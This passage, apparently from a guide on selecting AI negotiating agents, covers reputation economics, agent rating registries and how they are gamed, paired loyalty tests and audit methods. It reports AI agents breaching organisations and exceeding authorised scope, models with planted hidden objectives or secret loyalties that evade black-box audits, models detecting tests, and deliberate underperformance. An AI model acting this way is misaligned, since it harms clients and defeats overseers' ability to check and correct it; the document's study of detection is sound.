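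### When honesty pays

Suppose a provider earns a premium π of $5 a month from each client because clients trust it. It could gain G = $10 per client by cheating for a month, for example by running a cheaper model or taking secret commissions. If clients find out, they stop trusting the provider permanently, and it loses the premium from the next month on.

As in Mittal's formula for registries, δ is what a dollar next period is worth to the provider now. Suppose it is 0.95 from one month to the next, partly because the client may leave anyway. The lost premiums are then worth

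δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ ÷ (1 − δ) = $95.

If d is the chance that clients discover a month of cheating, honesty pays when d × $95 is at least G. In general, the condition is

d ≥ G(1 − δ) ÷ (δπ).

To deter cheating, clients must detect about 10.5% of cheated months if the provider's gain is $10, and about 42% if it is $40. The thresholds are the same for a provider that plans to cheat every month until clients find out.

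The threshold also depends on the provider's prospects. For a $10 gain, it is 2% if δ is 0.99, but 50% if δ falls to 0.8 because the provider is running out of money or its owners plan to close it. A long history is therefore less reassuring when the provider may not last.

The formula is a simple version of an argument in Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). They assumed that every customer hears about bad quality by the next period, which makes cheating as risky as possible. Even so, a firm whose price just covers its costs will cheat, because it has no premium to lose. A client who bargains the fee down to the provider's costs may therefore remove the provider's reason to stay honest.

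When a client leaves, the provider loses the fee minus any costs it could recover by leaving the business. In the earlier example, a skilled agent cost $55 per deal, of which $50 was for development. At a fee of $55 the provider makes no profit, but it still loses $50 towards its development costs whenever a client leaves. Klein and Leffler treat heavy advertising as a good sign for the same reason, because a firm can't recover that money once its name is worthless. This protection is weaker for software, since a provider can move the same code to a new brand.

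### When clients rarely find out

Even Project Deal's participants, who saw far more than an ordinary client does, rated deals by strong and weak agents as equally fair. The chance of discovery may therefore be tiny when an agent bargains badly. The same formula gives the monthly premium that a provider would need to stay honest:

| Chance that clients discover a cheated month | Premium needed, $10 gain | Premium needed, $40 gain |
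|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.53 | $2.11 |
| 10% | $5.26 | $21.05 |
| 1% | $52.63 | $210.53 |
| 0.1% | $526 | $2,105 |

At a 1% chance, the premium has to be more than five times what the provider could gain by cheating. Few clients would pay that much for honesty they can't observe.

A large number of clients can make up for this. Suppose a provider cheats 100 clients in the same month and each has an independent 1% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one notices is

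1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%,

which is above both thresholds. One client's discovery is also informative for the others when they all use the same prompt and model.

If clients share what they find, cheating even one client is a bad idea. The provider would risk the premiums from all 100 clients, worth $9,500. A 1% chance of losing them has an expected cost of $95, more than the $40 it could gain.

But clients may not share what they find. If only one in ten of those who notice tells the others, the chance of exposure from cheating all 100 falls to 9.5%, just too low to deter a provider that gains $10 from each. If nobody tells, the provider loses only the clients who notice, so the relevant chance is again the 1% chance that a given client notices. A provider can also cheat selectively, steering the client who buys one machine a year while honestly serving the one who compares agents every week.

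Businesses have reasons to keep quiet about their results with an agent. A purchasing manager may not want to admit that she overpaid, or to let dealers learn what her company pays. The client should also check whether the provider's contract forbids customers from discussing their results. A trade association whose members compare prices for similar machines would be more useful to the client than a page of testimonials.

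### One name on many products

A developer known for its chatbot may sell a negotiating agent under the same name, a practice called *umbrella branding*. This can make the developer more careful, because cheating on one product may hurt sales of the others. In Klein and Leffler's model, customers who learn that a firm has cheated stop buying any of its products whose quality they can't check beforehand.

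Suppose the developer earns a $5 premium from a client on its negotiator and $45 on other products. If the developer would lose all $50, the threshold for a $10 gain falls from 10.5% to 1.1%. But some of that $45 may not depend on trust. A client can see for herself whether a chatbot translates a letter well, so she may keep paying for the chatbot after learning that the negotiator favours partner dealers.

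A developer's fame is weaker evidence of its agent's skill, since Liang and Xu found that general capability is a poor guide to bargaining skill across developers. A good chatbot is also weak evidence that the developer's agent will be loyal, since the chatbot may never have handled a purchase on which somebody could pay a commission.

An unknown provider may use a leading developer's reputation by advertising that its agent runs on that developer's model. That reputation is evidence about the model, but not about the provider's income or its scaffold. In *The Quiet Bundling*, the scaffold accounted for most of Claude Code's bias, and a developer's good record would not have warned a client about that.

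Relying on the developer's name also lets a provider pass some of the cost of cheating on to other providers that use it. Klein and Leffler note that when customers can't tell which firm supplied a bad product, the whole industry loses sales, so each firm has less reason to maintain quality. If 200 equally large providers use the same model and clients blame the model for a bad deal, the provider responsible bears only one 200th of the lost business. The developer could protect its name by cutting off dishonest providers, but it may never see the prompts and commissions that would expose them.

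The client should therefore ask what the provider itself would lose if clients stopped trusting it. A firm that has served the same customers for years under its own name has more to lose than one that launched last month with another company's logo on its website.

### Reputation in a simulated labour market

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) tested how AI agents behave in a market that depends on ratings. The simulation, first released in December 2025, resembles a freelance website. In each of 100 rounds, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. Everyone can see an agent's rating for each type of task, but not its skill.

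The simulated platform chooses among bids by rating and price, with somewhat more weight on rating. It scores the agent's performance after each job and updates the rating, giving recent work more weight. Eight language models competed with two simple rules, one of which, called Greedy, always bid on the jobs with the largest budgets. These are some of the results:

| Agent | Share of the market | Average rating out of 5 | Winning bid as a share of the job's budget |
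|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 3.34 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 2.80 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 3.36 | 73% |
| Greedy | 5.2% | 3.33 | 80% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 2.68 | 86% |

GPT-5 won the second-largest market share despite having the second-lowest rating of the ten. Greedy had one of the best ratings but won little work. A provider's large customer base may therefore reflect its prices and sales strategy more than its quality.

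Changes to the market's rules also affected how much reputation was worth. When the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut one another, and the average winning bid across several versions of the simulation fell from 71% of the budget to 61%. Agents also trained less in the main experiment, though this effect was less consistent in the other versions. We would expect this danger from Klein and Leffler's argument, since price competition erodes the premium that makes a good reputation worth protecting.

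Clients' average benefit on the simulation's scale rose from 0.31 with ratings alone to 0.66 when Chiu and colleagues tied payment to the quality of the work.

AI agents can also do many jobs at once, so the best-rated ones can take most of the work. Chiu and colleagues measured this in runs where agents acted at random, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents get equal amounts and close to 1 when one gets nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.70 with a single type of task and 0.24 with 64 types, each with its own rating. A client hiring an agent to negotiate should look for a rating specific to negotiation, because an overall score may mostly reflect other tasks, such as writing emails.

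The simulation tests reputation under favourable conditions, because every finished job produces a score based on the agent's real performance and agents can't fake feedback. Nobody can score the food company's agent this way, because only the dealer knows how low the dealer would have gone.

### Ratings that anyone can write

Public ratings could help clients share what they find. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner or operator can rate it.

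Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, but few that a client could hire:

| Blockchain | Registered agents | Valid entry that lists a service | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
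| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 4% | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% | 90.6% | 86.8% |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove fraud, since a platform might fund many genuine reviewers. But the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and labels, which looks automated.

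On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the ratings had no proof of payment or link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a payment of the type that buyers use to pay agents in digital dollars.

The ratings are also hard to compare. Some reviewers rate from 0 to 5, others from 0 to 100, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars. ERC-8004 allows almost any number, so a single review can drastically change an average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that one more rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

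A limit of 100 would prevent this attack but not a slower one. To raise the average of n ratings from m to a target t, an attacker needs

n(t − m) ÷ (100 − t)

perfect scores, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 would need ten more to reach 90. The median agent needed only one. A rating on Base typically cost $0.0027, while the median agent there had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times as much.

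The designers of ERC-8004 warn against averaging all the ratings and expect outside services to decide which reviewers to trust. Xiong and colleagues found that no such system existed yet. Their results mostly concern small payments and agents that advertise trading in digital assets, so a rating service for business negotiators might do better. A second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, also found many registrations and little activity, according to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026).

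Payment records are harder to fake than reviews. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, propose rating an agent by how its payments connect to buyers and sellers that the client already trusts. They used 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, averaging about nine cents each. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers spent and was about 23 times harder than manipulating ratings from a standard method that looks for buyers with similar habits.

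But payments show only that customers bought from an agent, perhaps repeatedly. The owner of the food company would keep paying an agent that saved her $3,000, and a rating based on payments would count her as satisfied, even if a better agent would have saved her $7,000.

### Starting again under a new name

A provider with a bad reputation can close its website and open another. Klein and Leffler assume that a cheating firm can't return under a new name, but returning is often easy on the internet. In *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied what happens when people can freely discard their identities.

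In their model, players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2, and the partner loses 1. Other players can punish a cheat in the next round if names are permanent, but if players can freely change names, the cheat can return looking like a newcomer.

Established players can prevent this by treating every newcomer badly at first. A player who cheats then gains 1 point (2 instead of 1) but loses 2 in the next round (−1 instead of 1), so cheating leaves someone who will probably stay in the game worse off. Friedman and Resnick prove that in large groups where people sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement can sustain much more cooperation. But honest newcomers have to accept the same bad treatment.

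For a new AI provider, this treatment would probably mean a lower fee. If a provider that relaunches has to go without its $5 premium for six months, it loses about $25 per client rather than $95. The chance of discovery needed to keep it honest then rises from 10.5% to about 40% when it could gain $10 from dishonesty. If it could gain $40, even certain discovery would not be enough.

Charging an entry fee would also discourage relaunches, but it would keep out honest newcomers who can't afford it. Friedman and Resnick suggest having a trusted issuer give each participant only one identifier per market. The identifier doesn't reveal who they are, but they can't replace it to escape their record.

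ERC-8004 has no such limit. It also lets owners transfer an agent's identity, so a dishonest operator could buy an identity with a good record. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying every agent to a verified person or organisation, so that others can disregard many endorsements from one source. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) points out gaps in two simpler checks. Limiting registrations per address doesn't stop someone who has many addresses, and checking that a real person is behind an address doesn't stop that person from registering many agents.

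A business client can do much of the checking herself by looking up how long the company that signs the contract has existed, who runs it and whether they have closed a similar service before. She can learn little from a new company's clean record, though such a company isn't necessarily dishonest.

Even an established reputation can become a temptation. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that attracts more business as its reputation improves, and could at any time steal some of the money that clients entrust to it. Suppose it earns a fee of 1% of its monthly volume and δ is 0.95. If its reputation changes very slowly, the fees from staying honest forever are worth

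1% ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20%

of one month's volume. If the agent could steal more than 20% of the month's volume, a better reputation makes theft more tempting, because the amount it could steal grows faster than the value of its future fees. Below 20%, a better reputation makes honesty more attractive.

A negotiator that only takes commissions is well below this level. The $150 commission in the label-printer example was about 3% of the $4,750 price. But Gatta and colleagues assume that every betrayal damages the agent's reputation, which is realistic for theft but much less so for a secret commission.

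An agent that holds the client's money is more dangerous, since it could behave well on a hundred small purchases and then disappear with the payment for a large one. *AgentValve* (2026) argues that a reputation score doesn't limit how much a buyer who relies on it can lose. The client needs a separate cap on payments, however good the agent's rating.

### What came to light in 2026

Incidents in 2026 show which failures can damage a developer's reputation. In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, and OpenAI then found that its own agents had probably carried it out (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached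 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

A break-in can leave traces on the victim's computers, and the victim has a reason to investigate and warn others. But a poor bargain benefits the dealer, and the client usually doesn't know it happened. Journalists are also more likely to write about a hacked company than about one that overpaid by $4,000 for a packaging machine.

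These incidents still matter to a client who lets an agent sign contracts or make payments, because an agent that exceeds its authority could commit her to something she never approved. They are much weaker evidence about how well an agent bargains or whether it favours a sponsor. The agent she is considering may also use different models and safeguards from those tested.

The client should be careful about comparing developers by the number of incidents she has read about, because a developer that has four incidents and discloses them all looks worse than one that has ten and discloses three. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is also mixed evidence. The model had a serious fault, but the company gave up a planned release because of it, as a developer with a valuable name to protect should.

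The value of a clean record depends on how often failures become public. Suppose 30% of developers have a certain fault. If the fault has a 50% chance of becoming public each year, a developer with five clean years has only about a 1% chance of having it. If the yearly chance is 1%, five clean years lower the probability only from 30% to 29%. Five years without a known break-in would therefore be good evidence of a developer's security, but the owner of the food company would learn almost nothing about her agent's loyalty from five years without a known case of steering.

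## Testing candidates before the real deal

A client can learn more about an agent by testing it than by studying its provider's record. In a practice negotiation she controls the dealer, so she knows both sides' price limits and can calculate how much of the surplus the agent won, which she can't do from a real invoice. She can also change one fact about the dealer, such as whether it pays the agent's provider, and see whether that changes how hard the agent bargains.

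### Building practice negotiations

The best practice cases use products the client buys. Zhang and colleagues can run TERMS-Bench on these products with only a typical price for each one, its past low and high, and the facts a buyer would normally see. A purchasing department can find most of this in its records.

The client then chooses two limits for each case. The label printer's limits, $5,000 and $4,000, have a midpoint of $4,500. To make a case where the right outcome is no deal, she puts the dealer's limit above the buyer's. With the same midpoint and a gap of $300, the company would pay at most $4,350 and the dealer would want at least $4,650. A small gap makes the case harder, because the agent can easily mistake it for a deal with little room to bargain. About a third of the cases could be like this, as in TERMS-Bench.

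The test also needs someone or something to play the dealer. As in the benchmarks, this could be a simple program, which treats every candidate alike, or a language model, which is more realistic but less consistent. A staff member is the most realistic choice but also the most expensive. Whichever she picks, every candidate should face the same dealer, with the same limits and the same side making the first offer.

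The agent needs a way to reach this dealer, such as an email address the client set up. Some agents may deal only with sellers in the provider's network. To test these agents, the client needs the provider's help, and the provider could then supply a better agent for the test than for real deals.

Candidates should also be tested with the instructions and account that the client will use later. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, the request for a table nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations, though it was only about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) long. The customer's profile can matter as much. In the flight-booking experiment by Wu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro recommended the expensive sponsored flight to 74% of well-off customers and 27% of disadvantaged ones. A trial with different instructions or a different profile could therefore mislead the client about how a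 candidate will behave.

Suppose the food company tries two agents on five cases:

| Case | Company's maximum | Dealer's minimum | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label printer | $5,000 | $4,000 | $4,350 (0.65) | $4,500 (0.50) |
| Pallet wrapper | $3,200 | $2,400 | $2,800 (0.50) | $2,720 (0.60) |
| Scales | $900 | $700 | No deal (0) | $800 (0.50) |
| Conveyor | $12,000 | $10,000 | $10,500 (0.75) | $11,000 (0.50) |
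| Freezer | $4,350 | $4,650 | Walked away | $4,700 |

The figures in brackets are surplus shares. Over the four cases where a deal was possible, A averages 0.475 and B averages 0.525. The owner should score the freezer separately, because there is no surplus to share. B agreed to pay $350 more than the company's maximum. Ordinary code could block this in a real purchase, but it is still a bad sign.

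B's lead of 0.05 means very little, because the two agents would have tied if A had bought the scales for $860 instead of walking away.

### How many cases a skill test needs

The number of cases depends on how much results vary and how small a difference the client wants to detect. The margins of error in TERMS-Bench imply that the surplus share has a standard deviation near 0.25 from one negotiation to the next. If each agent plays its own set of cases, the number each needs is

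n = 2 × 0.25² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²,

where d is the true difference between the agents. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the agents are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For d = 0.05, the formula gives about 390 negotiations per agent.

Testing both agents on the same cases can reduce this number. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two kinds of random variation. One comes from which questions are in the test, and the other from the model giving different answers to the same question. Comparing agents case by case removes much of the first kind, because a case that is hard for one agent tends to be hard for the other. Running each case several times and averaging the results reduces the second kind.

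If identical cases halve the variance of the comparison, each agent needs only about 200 negotiations to detect a difference of 0.05:

| True difference in surplus share | Cases per agent, separate sets | Cases per agent, identical sets | Chance that the better agent leads after 20 identical cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2,450 | 1,230 | 64% |
| 0.05 | 390 | 200 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 98 | 49 | 96% |
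| 0.17 | 34 | 17 | over 99% |

A difference of 0.17 is about the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro in TERMS-Bench.

The halved variance is an assumption, but the client can check it after the first 50 cases. She subtracts one agent's share from the other's in each case and calculates the standard deviation of the differences. If it is around 0.35, giving both agents the same cases hasn't helped, while around 0.25 means it has halved the variance.

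The last column matters more to someone who has to choose an agent. A researcher needs strong evidence that one agent is better before publishing a ranking, but the owner of the food company has to hire one of the two anyway, so she can hire whichever is ahead. After only 20 identical cases, she picks the better agent about 81% of the time if the difference is 0.05. If the difference is smaller, she is more likely to pick the wrong agent, but the mistake also matters less.

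Testing on those 20 cases raises her chance of hiring the stronger agent from 50% to roughly 80%, the improvement assumed in the earlier estimate of what choosing carefully is worth. To forecast how much the winner will save her, she needs to test it again on fresh cases, just as a provider should before publishing its best score.

### Why households should share a test

A household can't use its own purchases to compare two agents. At five purchases a year, it would need 156 years to make the 780 required to detect a difference of 0.05, and it still wouldn't know the sellers' limits. Practice negotiations are faster, but at $10 each in fees and computing, running 200 for each of two agents would cost $4,000, and even 20 for each would cost $400. Careful selection was worth only $12 to $72 a year to the household in the earlier example.

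Buyers can solve most of this problem by sharing tests, because one test is useful to everyone who might hire the same agent. If a consumer organisation spent $40,000 on a test, 4,000 households could pay for it at $10 each. Small firms could share a test through a trade association, and each could contribute a few past purchases as test cases. The result would show how well the agents buy for the group as a whole, so a firm with unusual needs might still want to test a few cases of its own.

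Shared tests have a free-rider problem. If the organisation publishes the results, people who didn't pay for the tests can read them, so many will wait for others to pay. Charging for access helps, as does including the cost in a membership fee that people already pay for other reasons.

The organisation should sign up for each agent through several ordinary accounts. If it announces itself, a provider could give the test account a stronger model or more computing time. It should also replace the test cases after publishing them.

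### Testing loyalty in pairs

To test loyalty, the client runs each case twice, once with a dealer that has no connection to the agent's provider or developer, and once with a dealer that has a connection the client suspects might matter, such as a commission. The product, limits, opening offer and dealer's behaviour stay the same. If the agent wins less from the connected dealer, the difference is an estimate of what divided loyalty costs the client.

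Suppose the food company runs 100 label-printer cases with two candidates. Some of the cases involve a dealer that pays commissions to A's provider but has no connection to B's. The average gains on a $1,000 surplus are:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Unconnected dealer | $690 | $610 |
| Dealer that pays A's provider | $560 | $600 |
| Difference | $130 | $10 |

Each agent runs all 100 cases in both versions. If the differences have a standard deviation of $250 across cases, the margin of error is about $49. A's $130 loss is therefore too large to attribute to chance, but B's $10 loss is small enough to be chance.

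Any agent might bargain differently with this dealer, for example because the dealer is famous, so B serves as a comparison. B has no commercial reason to favour the dealer, which makes its $10 loss an estimate of the effect of fame. Subtracting that $10 leaves $120 that A's connection could explain, with a margin of error of about $69. The owner should also run the test in reverse, with a dealer that pays B's provider.

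A's bias doesn't necessarily make it the wrong choice. If a share f of the company's purchases comes from dealers that pay A's provider, A wins $690 − $130f on average and B wins $610 − $10f. A is the better choice if f is below two thirds. If f is one fifth, A wins $664 on average and B wins $608. Someone who tested only for loyalty would then reject the more valuable agent, at least if B has no expensive connections of its own.

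The test has to reproduce whatever triggers the bias. A provider's software might recognise its partners by an account number, so giving a practice dealer a partner's name wouldn't trigger the bias. The client could ask the provider to register the practice dealer as a partner, but the provider would then know which negotiations were tests. An independent auditor with access to the provider's system could register the dealer more discreetly.

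The client also has to know which dealers to test. If the provider won't name the ones that pay it, she can test the dealers she uses most. If she tests 20 of them with the usual 5% threshold, she can expect about one false alarm even if the agent is completely loyal, so she should retest any suspicious dealer on new cases.

### Telling loyalty from brand preference

Brand preference can seriously distort a paired test. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied how 12 models choose among search results for products, hotels and academic papers. Nobody paid the models to favour any website, but every model preferred some and avoided others. All 12 favoured products from Walmart, and only two favoured those from Target. If a client tested an agent whose provider had a deal with Walmart by comparing Walmart with an unknown shop, she might wrongly blame the deal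 for a preference that all 12 models shared.

To isolate the effect of a website's name, Song and colleagues paired items that met the same requirements, one from a favoured website and one from a disfavoured one. They showed each item under both website names and in both positions, leaving its title and description unchanged. For shopping, models chose an item 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it had the favoured name. A client can use the same method to test whether an agent is biased when it draws up a list of sellers, before any bargaining begins.

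These preferences can hurt the client even if nobody is disloyal. In ordinary searches, Song and colleagues looked at pairs of items where one met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose only one of them. The typical model chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favoured website and the better item came from a disfavoured one, but only 2% of the time when the websites were reversed.

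Some of the preference seems to come from missing information. When a product description didn't include a price, models sometimes assumed that a shop they favoured would be cheap. Adding the same price to both descriptions made all five models tested choose the favoured shop less often, by 3 to 28 percentage points. Telling the models that the shop had nothing to do with the price made almost no difference. The client should therefore give the agent the same full details about both dealers, including delivery and warranty.

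Training can produce such a preference without anyone intending it. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products, and put one invented shop's name on the better product 80% of the time. When the models later chose between equally good products, they picked that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time. A client can measure a bias like this with a paired test, but can't learn from the test whether somebody paid for the bias.

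Comparing the agent with one from another company helps with this problem. Finke and Casper (2026) used the same idea in *Corporate Loyalty* to study models' attitudes to their own developers. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They then tested whether each company's models were kinder about that company than about the others, allowing for how kind each model was in general and how other companies' models treated the same stories. They found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were kinder about their own developers, but found no evidence of this for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

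The effect ranged from 0.148 for xAI to 0.036 for OpenAI, on a scale where 1 means complete partiality. Finke and Casper conclude that people can't detect biases like these in normal use and need mid- to large-scale statistical tests. Betley and colleagues needed even more data for a similar question. They showed models the same post about the future of AI, changed only the company tagged in it, and collected 21,000 answers from each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google.

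A small bargaining bias would be just as hard to find. If an agent loses 0.45 of the surplus to connected dealers, as the skilled but disloyal agent did in the earlier example, ten pairs should be enough to detect the bias. A loss of 0.05 takes about 200 pairs to detect, and a loss of 0.02 takes about 1,230.

The client should test candidates on negotiations, even though news stories would be easier to use. OpenAI's models were partial in Finke and Casper's study, but GPT-5.5 gave the same probability in Betley and colleagues' experiment whether or not the post tagged OpenAI. Neither result shows how the model would bargain with a dealer that sold OpenAI's products.

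### What a clean record proves

Some disloyal acts are visible in a single negotiation. An agent might tell the dealer its client's maximum price, or recommend a sponsor without mentioning the sponsorship. The client can count such acts, though she may find none.

If the true rate of disloyal acts is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%. For 300 trials, that is about 1%. A useful shortcut is 3 ÷ n:

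| Trials without a disloyal act | Highest plausible rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-100 fault | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost 0% | 5% |

A 300-trial test therefore has about a three-in-four chance of missing a fault that appears once in 1,000 deals. How much this matters depends on what the fault costs. A firm that makes 5,000 purchases a year would have about five such deals. If each cost $450, like the disloyal label-printer deal, the firm would lose $2,250 a year, less than the cost of thousands of extra trials. The same rate would be much more worrying if the agent might leak the firm's maximum bid for a $2 million contract.

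The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the real deals. Suppose the agent is disloyal only on purchases above $50,000, and only 10 of the client's 300 trials are that large. Even if all ten are clean, the true rate of disloyalty on large purchases could be as high as 26%. If she tested none that large, she has learned nothing about them. Her trials should therefore include expensive purchases and the dealers most likely to pay commissions, even if they make up a small part of her usual business.

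A client also learns much less from repeating one case 300 times than from running 300 different ones. Wu and colleagues reworded their sponsorship instruction in two ways to check that their results didn't depend on its exact phrasing. The client can similarly vary the product, the dealer's tone and the wording of her request.

Models may detect a test and behave differently than they would in a real deal. Black-box tests are even weaker when someone has deliberately hidden an allegiance in a model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found them unreliable for detecting such allegiances.

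### Audits that found hidden objectives

A paired test checks for a bias that the client already suspects. An audit for hidden objectives is harder because the auditor doesn't know what to look for.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how often auditors succeed. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it wouldn't admit to when asked directly. Some were close to disloyalty, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions or a tendency to promote itself. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any of the ten was right:

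| What the auditor could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Also have it continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Also have it write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Also write the beginnings of many of its answers | 51.6% |

In the last three rows, a second AI model supplied a large and varied set of prompts. The same three techniques gave almost no improvement when the auditor had to write its own prompts.

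These techniques require more than an ordinary chat window, but none requires access to the model's parameters. A client who hires a finished negotiating service usually gets only the first row. Her provider may get little more if it rents the model from a developer. If the model is open-weight, the provider or an auditor can use all the techniques.

The extra access greatly helped the auditor detect one behaviour that resembles favouritism. Some models gave only positive feedback to people who worked for Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An auditor limited to chatting with the model rarely discovered this. When the auditor could also have the model write the user's messages, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work for Anthropic. This clue helped the auditor succeed in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

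Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models. On the other groups, they made little difference or lowered the success rate, partly because they gave the auditor false leads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, likewise reports that current versions of these tools don't clearly help AI auditors.

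Internal access can still help confirm a suspicion. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a test on two models that researchers had given hidden objectives, including promoting an invented dessert brand. The researchers found patterns of internal activity that were 5 to 22 times as strong when the models pursued these objectives, and suppressing the patterns stopped the behaviour. Unlike the researchers, however, an auditor hired by the food company would not already know which questions would bring out each objective.

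Another approach is to train a model to report its own objectives. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) tests this with hidden instructions such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they are far more expensive. The method requires retraining the model, which a client can almost never do.

Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which human auditors also succeeded, with three of four teams finding a hidden objective without knowing beforehand what it was. In another exercise they cite, outside access was not enough to identify models that deliberately performed below their ability. That failure is a bad sign for anyone trying to catch a disloyal negotiator, since an agent may favour certain dealers by not trying its hardest.

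A real client might have more or less success than these rates suggest. Allowing ten guesses is generous, because a client given ten suspicions would still have to find out which was true. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge during ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which evaluates tools for explaining models' behaviour, says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours would help as much with natural ones. But the auditor ran on a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

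### Who can screen for what, and at what price

A firm that makes 5,000 purchases a year can test both skill and suspected bias within the $40,000 budget from the earlier example. Suppose it spends half on staff time to build the cases and the dealer, and the other half on 2,000 practice negotiations at $10 each. With four candidates, that allows 500 negotiations per agent:

- 200 in which a deal is possible
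- 100 in which no deal is right
- 200 that repeat the first group with a connected dealer.

The repeats make loyalty cheaper to test because the skill test already supplies half of each pair. The budget covers one connected dealer per agent, and each extra dealer costs another $2,000 per agent. The results apply only to the agent versions tested.

A small firm can learn something useful about skill by testing each agent on the same 20 cases, which costs $400 in negotiation fees for two agents, if the simulated dealer is simple enough to build in a few hours. Twenty cases are unlikely to reveal a small bias toward one dealer, so the firm should share a loyalty test with other buyers. A household should share both tests.

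Testing for rare faults quickly gets expensive. At $10 each, 300 clean trials cost $3,000 and indicate that the rate of visible disloyal acts is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 clean trials and $30,000, which makes sense for a large buyer or a group but not for a single small firm.

A client can't reliably detect an objective hidden in the model itself by spending more on practice negotiations. The developer, an auditor with the developer's cooperation, or anyone testing an open-weight model can use the better tools. Even with the best tools, the auditor in AuditBench missed the planted behaviour in 42% of its investigations. A client should therefore treat a clean audit as some reassurance about the model, and rely on paired tests and payment records for the more ordinary risk that a dealer is paying her agent's provider.

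## Setting terms that weak or disloyal providers refuse

Practice negotiations take time and money. A client can also learn about a provider from the terms it accepts, because a contract that is profitable for a good provider can lose money for a bad one. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) studied this kind of sorting in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*. In their model, insurers can't see which customers are high risks, but customers reveal their risk by the policies they choose.

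Suppose a car insurer charges $250 less for a policy that leaves the driver to pay the first $2,000 of any damage. A careful driver with a 5% chance of a crash expects to pay $100 of that, so the cheaper policy saves her $150 on average. A reckless driver with a 20% chance expects to pay $400, so he does better with full cover. The two kinds of driver choose different policies, but the careful ones end up with less cover than they would like. Similarly, a skilled provider of AI agents may have to put some of its income at risk to stand out from weak providers.

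### A bonus that only skilled providers want

Suppose it costs any provider $20 to handle a purchase. The owner of the food company offers no fixed fee, only a $40 bonus if the agent meets a savings target:

| Provider | Chance of meeting the target | Expected bonus | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 80% | $32 | $12 |
| Weak | 30% | $12 | −$8 |

Only the skilled provider accepts. A flat fee of $32 would cost the owner the same on average, but the weak provider would accept it too and make $12 per purchase.

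A provider that meets the target with probability p accepts a bonus B only if

p × B ≥ $20.

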